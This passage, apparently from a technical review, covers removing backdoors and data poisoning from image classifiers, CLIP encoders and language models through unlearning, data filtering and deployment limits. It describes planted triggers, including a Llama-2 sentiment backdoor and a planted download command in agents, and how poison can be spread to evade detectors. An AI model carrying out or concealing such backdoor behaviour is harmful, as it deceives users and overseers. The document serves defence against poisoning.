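Fine-tuning on clean data worked best against indiscriminate poisoning, coming within three points of retraining. This makes sense because indiscriminate poison causes mistakes on ordinary images, which clean data correct directly. Clean fine-tuning usually failed against targeted poisoning. Pawelczyk and colleagues write that SCRUB completely fails against indiscriminate poisoning, but in their results it raised accuracy by as much as 14.5 points.

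The other treatments may not have saved any compute. The retraining figure rises from 87.04% at two epochs to 89.24% at ten. If these figures come from retraining for the same number of epochs as the other treatments, retraining worked better and used no more compute.

The team offers two explanations for the failures and tested both on simple regression models. First, poisoned examples moved the parameters further than the same number of random clean examples did, so undoing their effect takes more steps. Second, the poisoned examples moved the parameters in a direction nearly orthogonal to the clean gradients. The team concludes that an unlearning method has to train on the poisoned examples themselves.

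Gradient ascent does that, by raising the loss on the poisoned examples, but it has a different weakness. Suppose a classifier gives probability $p_k$ to label $k$ by way of a score $z_k$, and the attacker's label is $y^*$. The gradients of the loss $-\log p_{y^*}$ are

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial z_{y^*}}=p_{y^*}-1,\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial z_k}=p_k\quad(k\neq y^*)$$

A step of gradient ascent lowers the score of the attacker's label and raises all the others, correct or not. The trigger can therefore keep its influence and produce a different wrong answer. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, show how a low attack success rate (ASR) can hide this. They planted a backdoor in Llama-2 that made it label film reviews as positive when a sentence had an unusual structure. After treatment with a gentler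 method related to gradient ascent, the model labelled only 5.96% of triggered negative reviews as positive. But its accuracy on all triggered reviews averaged 66.89%, compared with 78.99% for a retrained model. Since there were only two labels, it must have labelled many positive reviews negative. An owner who knows the trigger should measure accuracy on triggered inputs as well as the ASR.

Chapagain and colleagues' own method adds the trigger to clean text and trains the model to give the same answer with and without it. In the same test, triggered accuracy rose to 79.35%. The method beat the strongest alternative in 30 of 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack. It failed badly in some of the others, including one where triggered accuracy was 46.80%, compared with 78.50% for a retrained model. The method also has to estimate the trigger from examples that a detector has flagged,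 and the researchers didn't measure the detector's accuracy.

Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) report more success with gradient ascent in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*. They poisoned the fine-tuning data of nine summarisation models, without using a trigger, so that the summaries became toxic, biased or false, or reversed the sentiment of the source. Their defence estimates how strongly each training example influenced the model, checks the most influential fifth for suspicious content, then takes at most 50 small ascent steps on the flagged examples. It stops early if the quality of ordinary summaries drops.

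With 10% of the data poisoned, unlearning removed the planted behaviour in 85.3% of cases and barely affected ordinary summaries. Rerunning the fine-tuning without the flagged examples removed it in 100%. Unlearning took 14 minutes and rerunning took 18, and both first require 14 minutes to find the poison. Saving four minutes hardly justifies leaving the behaviour in place in about 15% of cases. Unlearning is easier to justify for larger models, where each attempt takes about eight minutes and each rerun takes several hours.

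### Unlearning when some of the poison is missing

Model owners rarely know whether they have found every poisoned example. Many unlearning methods also train on the rest of the original dataset to protect the model's accuracy, so any poisoned examples the owner missed can renew the backdoor.

Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* that missing some of the poison matters more when the poisoned examples share a pattern. Randomly mislabelled images have no common pattern, so a few that remain have little effect on how the network classifies other images. Images with a trigger all reinforce the same rule, so the network can relearn it from a few of them. REM adds new neurons to the network, redirects the effect of the remaining poison into them during training, and then switches them off. The team tested it with between 10% and 100% of the poison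 identified, and report that it was the only method to do well across all the types of corruption they tried. Their tests used small images and classifiers, and REM requires the model's owner to still have the training data.

Another approach is to edit only the weights that matter most for the known poison, without using the rest of the data. In tests by Goel and colleagues, one such method, selective synaptic dampening, worked when they had identified only 10% of the triggered images, far fewer than retraining needed. But it lowered accuracy on other CIFAR-10 images by about nine points, and it failed completely when the attacker had swapped labels between two classes. The confusion between classes was spread over many weights, unlike the trigger, which depended on a few that stood out.

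An attacker can also make poison harder to find. When Thota and Nilizadeh spread the poison across examples with high, medium and low influence, their detector found 73.8% of it, down from 90.4%. Their results table still shows the behaviour removed in 89.2% of cases, though their introduction gives 78–82% for such attacks. *MUBox* (2025), a comparison of unlearning methods that assumes the owner has found all the poison, reports that their effectiveness still varies a great deal with the type and setting of the attack.

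### Filtering the training data

A good filter is useful before the first training run as well as before retraining. Yang and colleagues proposed one for CLIP that uses an existing pair of encoders to compare each image with its caption and drops mismatches. They found that it greatly weakened their attacks while the model stayed useful. The filter is suited to false captions, such as an aeroplane captioned as a sheep. It can't be expected to catch a trigger on an image whose caption is true, and its encoders must be clean.

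Huang and colleagues look for unusual neighbourhoods instead. They first train CLIP on the suspect data, then compare the embeddings in random batches. For an item $q$ with nearest neighbours $N_k(q)$, one of their scores is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

where $d_k$ is the distance to an item's $k$-th nearest neighbour. A high score means that $q$ is much more isolated than the items around it. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a poisoned pair in a batch of 1,024 has about a 90% chance of being the only one, so its nearest neighbours are clean and far away.

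Scoring the dataset took 15 minutes on four GPUs. After the team removed the most isolated 10% of examples and retrained, the attack success rate was below 1% for most triggers and slightly higher for the rest. For the patch trigger, removing 1% was enough. Detection was less reliable with a vision transformer, especially when the captions were true, so the team recommends filtering with a ResNet-50 and then training whatever network the owner wants.

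Removing 10% of the data to catch 0.01% means that at least 99.9% of the discarded pairs are clean. This is a sensible trade for web images, because missing poison is so much worse than losing clean data. Suppose an attacker plants $P$ examples and needs $m$ of them to get through. The filter's recall, the share of the poison it catches, must then satisfy

$$\text{recall}>1-\frac{m}{P}$$

If 250 poisoned documents are enough to compromise a model, a filter must catch more than 95% of them when there are 5,000, or more than 99.5% when there are 50,000. Targeted poisoning of CLIP is even harder to filter out, because three image-text pairs are sometimes enough. A filter that catches each pair with 95% probability, independently of the others, has an 86% chance of catching all three.

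*DIFT* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) filters data during training. It works with encoders that learn from images alone, and looks for images whose embeddings are unusually close together. This method and the search for isolated items exploit the same cluster. A few hundred triggered images form a dense group in the full dataset, but one of them looks isolated in a small random batch.

DIFT checks the suspicious images against ten known clean images per class, and then adds other images that resemble the confirmed suspects, which raises recall. Next, it fine-tunes the encoder to push the embeddings $x_i$ of the $n$ suspects apart, by minimising approximately

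$$-\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_i\lVert x_i\rVert^2$$

where the second term stops the embeddings from growing without limit. Training then continues on the remaining images.

With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, DIFT lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 99.0% to 2.0%, and accuracy from 87.4% to 87.0%. A simpler filter followed by retraining left an ASR of 47.4%, probably because it missed too much of the poison. Without the step that pushes suspected examples apart, DIFT left an ASR of 86.4%. Removing poison partway through training is therefore not enough, because the rest of the run is just clean fine-tuning of a model that already has the backdoor. The poisoning rate in these tests was 100 times the one that works on CLIP, and a smaller cluster of poisoned examples might be harder to find.

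### A small classifier with its training data

Someone who owns a small image classifier and still has its training data should filter the data and retrain. Retraining takes little compute, and the filter can be aggressive because losing some clean images does little harm.

The choice of filter depends on whether the owner has noticed a suspicious mistake by the classifier. If so, *Delta-Influence* can trace that one mistake back to the training images responsible. If not, the owner can use the method in *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026), which trains a second model to learn the backdoor and forget the clean images. The second model then has a low loss on poisoned images and a high loss on most clean ones, though the two groups overlap slightly.

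If the poisoned images have wrong labels, correcting them may be better than deleting the images. Suppose the owner finds 400 of the 500 images that contain the trigger. Deleting those leaves 100 that train the model to respond to the trigger and none that train it not to. If the owner corrects their labels instead, four in five triggered images train the model to give the right answer. Min and colleagues had very good results when they fine-tuned on triggered images with correct labels, though they had no missed poison to deal with. Correcting labels does nothing against an attack that uses correctly labelled images.

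The owner should start the new run from random parameters, then test the result like any other cleaned model. If a known trigger still works, the filter missed too many poisoned examples, and the owner should search the data again. Fine-tuning is a reasonable stopgap during this process.

### A downloaded encoder

The shop that downloaded CLIP to sort product photographs has no access to the pre-training data, so it can't filter the data, retrain on it or identify examples to unlearn. If it has a specific reason to distrust the encoder, the easiest remedy is to download a different one from a publisher it trusts more. Cleaning makes sense when no good substitute exists, or as a precaution when the shop has no particular suspicion.

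The shop needs only a classifier, so it should fine-tune the whole encoder on its own labelled photographs instead of training a classifier on frozen embeddings. Bansal and colleagues found that this worked against a patch trigger. The shop has far fewer photographs than they did, so it may lose more accuracy and should try several learning rates.

A company that uses CLIP for image search is better off with PAR, perhaps with synthetic pairs, if it can accept some loss of accuracy. If the concern is a false link between ordinary concepts, briefly fine-tuning on clean captions that mention those concepts may be enough.

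*LoRA as Oracle* (2026) describes another option for someone who has downloaded a finished classifier. The method tries to reconstruct a trigger without any poisoned data. If the result is a compact pattern, the method trains a small add-on to the network to remove that trigger. If the result is large and diffuse, the reconstruction has probably failed, and the method falls back on brief fine-tuning with clean data. This is a sensible way to choose between the two, but the fallback has all the weaknesses of plain fine-tuning, so an owner who ends up using it has reason to be more cautious.

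None of this can show that an encoder is free of unknown triggers. The shop can probably accept the risk, since the worst likely result is a misfiled product. A company that uses the same encoder to screen for banned images faces a determined adversary and has much more to lose, so it should not rely on cleaning alone.

### A language model trained on a suspect web corpus

A developer who learns that a web corpus may contain poison can filter the data and retrain, but retraining can cost millions of dollars and the filter may still miss a few hundred poisoned documents. Retraining is unlikely to be worth the cost unless the developer knows what to look for.

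The most useful information is therefore where the poison came from. If it came from one group of websites, the developer can drop everything from those sites without judging individual documents. If the sites were added late in training, an earlier checkpoint may be clean. Rerunning the last 10% of training for an 8-billion-parameter Llama would take about 146,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $290,000 at the same assumed price. But developers usually shuffle their data, which spreads the poison through the whole run and leaves no useful checkpoint clean.

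If the developer knows the behaviour but not the trigger, training against the behaviour is the best first attempt, since it worked on the language-switching backdoor of Souly and colleagues. If the developer knows neither, ordinary post-training may weaken the poison, but it can't be relied on, as Hu and colleagues found with command-line agents. The developer should then treat the model as possibly backdoored, save the better filter for the next pre-training run, and decide what the current model may safely do.

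### Limiting what the model can do

Limits on deployment can prevent much of the harm from a backdoor even if nobody knows the trigger, though they don't remove the backdoor itself. If an agent has no internet access, the download command that Hu and colleagues planted will fail. If the agent needs some access, the developer can allow only a short list of sites and keep passwords and customer data out of its reach.

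The developer can require a person's approval for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting files, making payments or releasing code. The person must be able to spot what is wrong, which is easy with a strange download and much harder with a subtle flaw in a long program. Automatic tests and a review by an unrelated model can help, as long as that model wasn't trained on the same poisoned data.

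The developer can also limit who can send the model input containing the trigger. A model that reads only a company's own documents is less exposed than one that reads messages from strangers, although an ordinary file path or a future date can set off some backdoors without an attacker's help. Customers should not be able to fine-tune a suspect model, because fine-tuning could restore the backdoor.

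These limits work best when the harm requires an action that the developer can block. They do little about a model that favours one company's products or states a falsehood, because the answer itself is harmful. If the developer can't remove or tolerate this behaviour, they have to keep the model from being used on that subject or replace the model.
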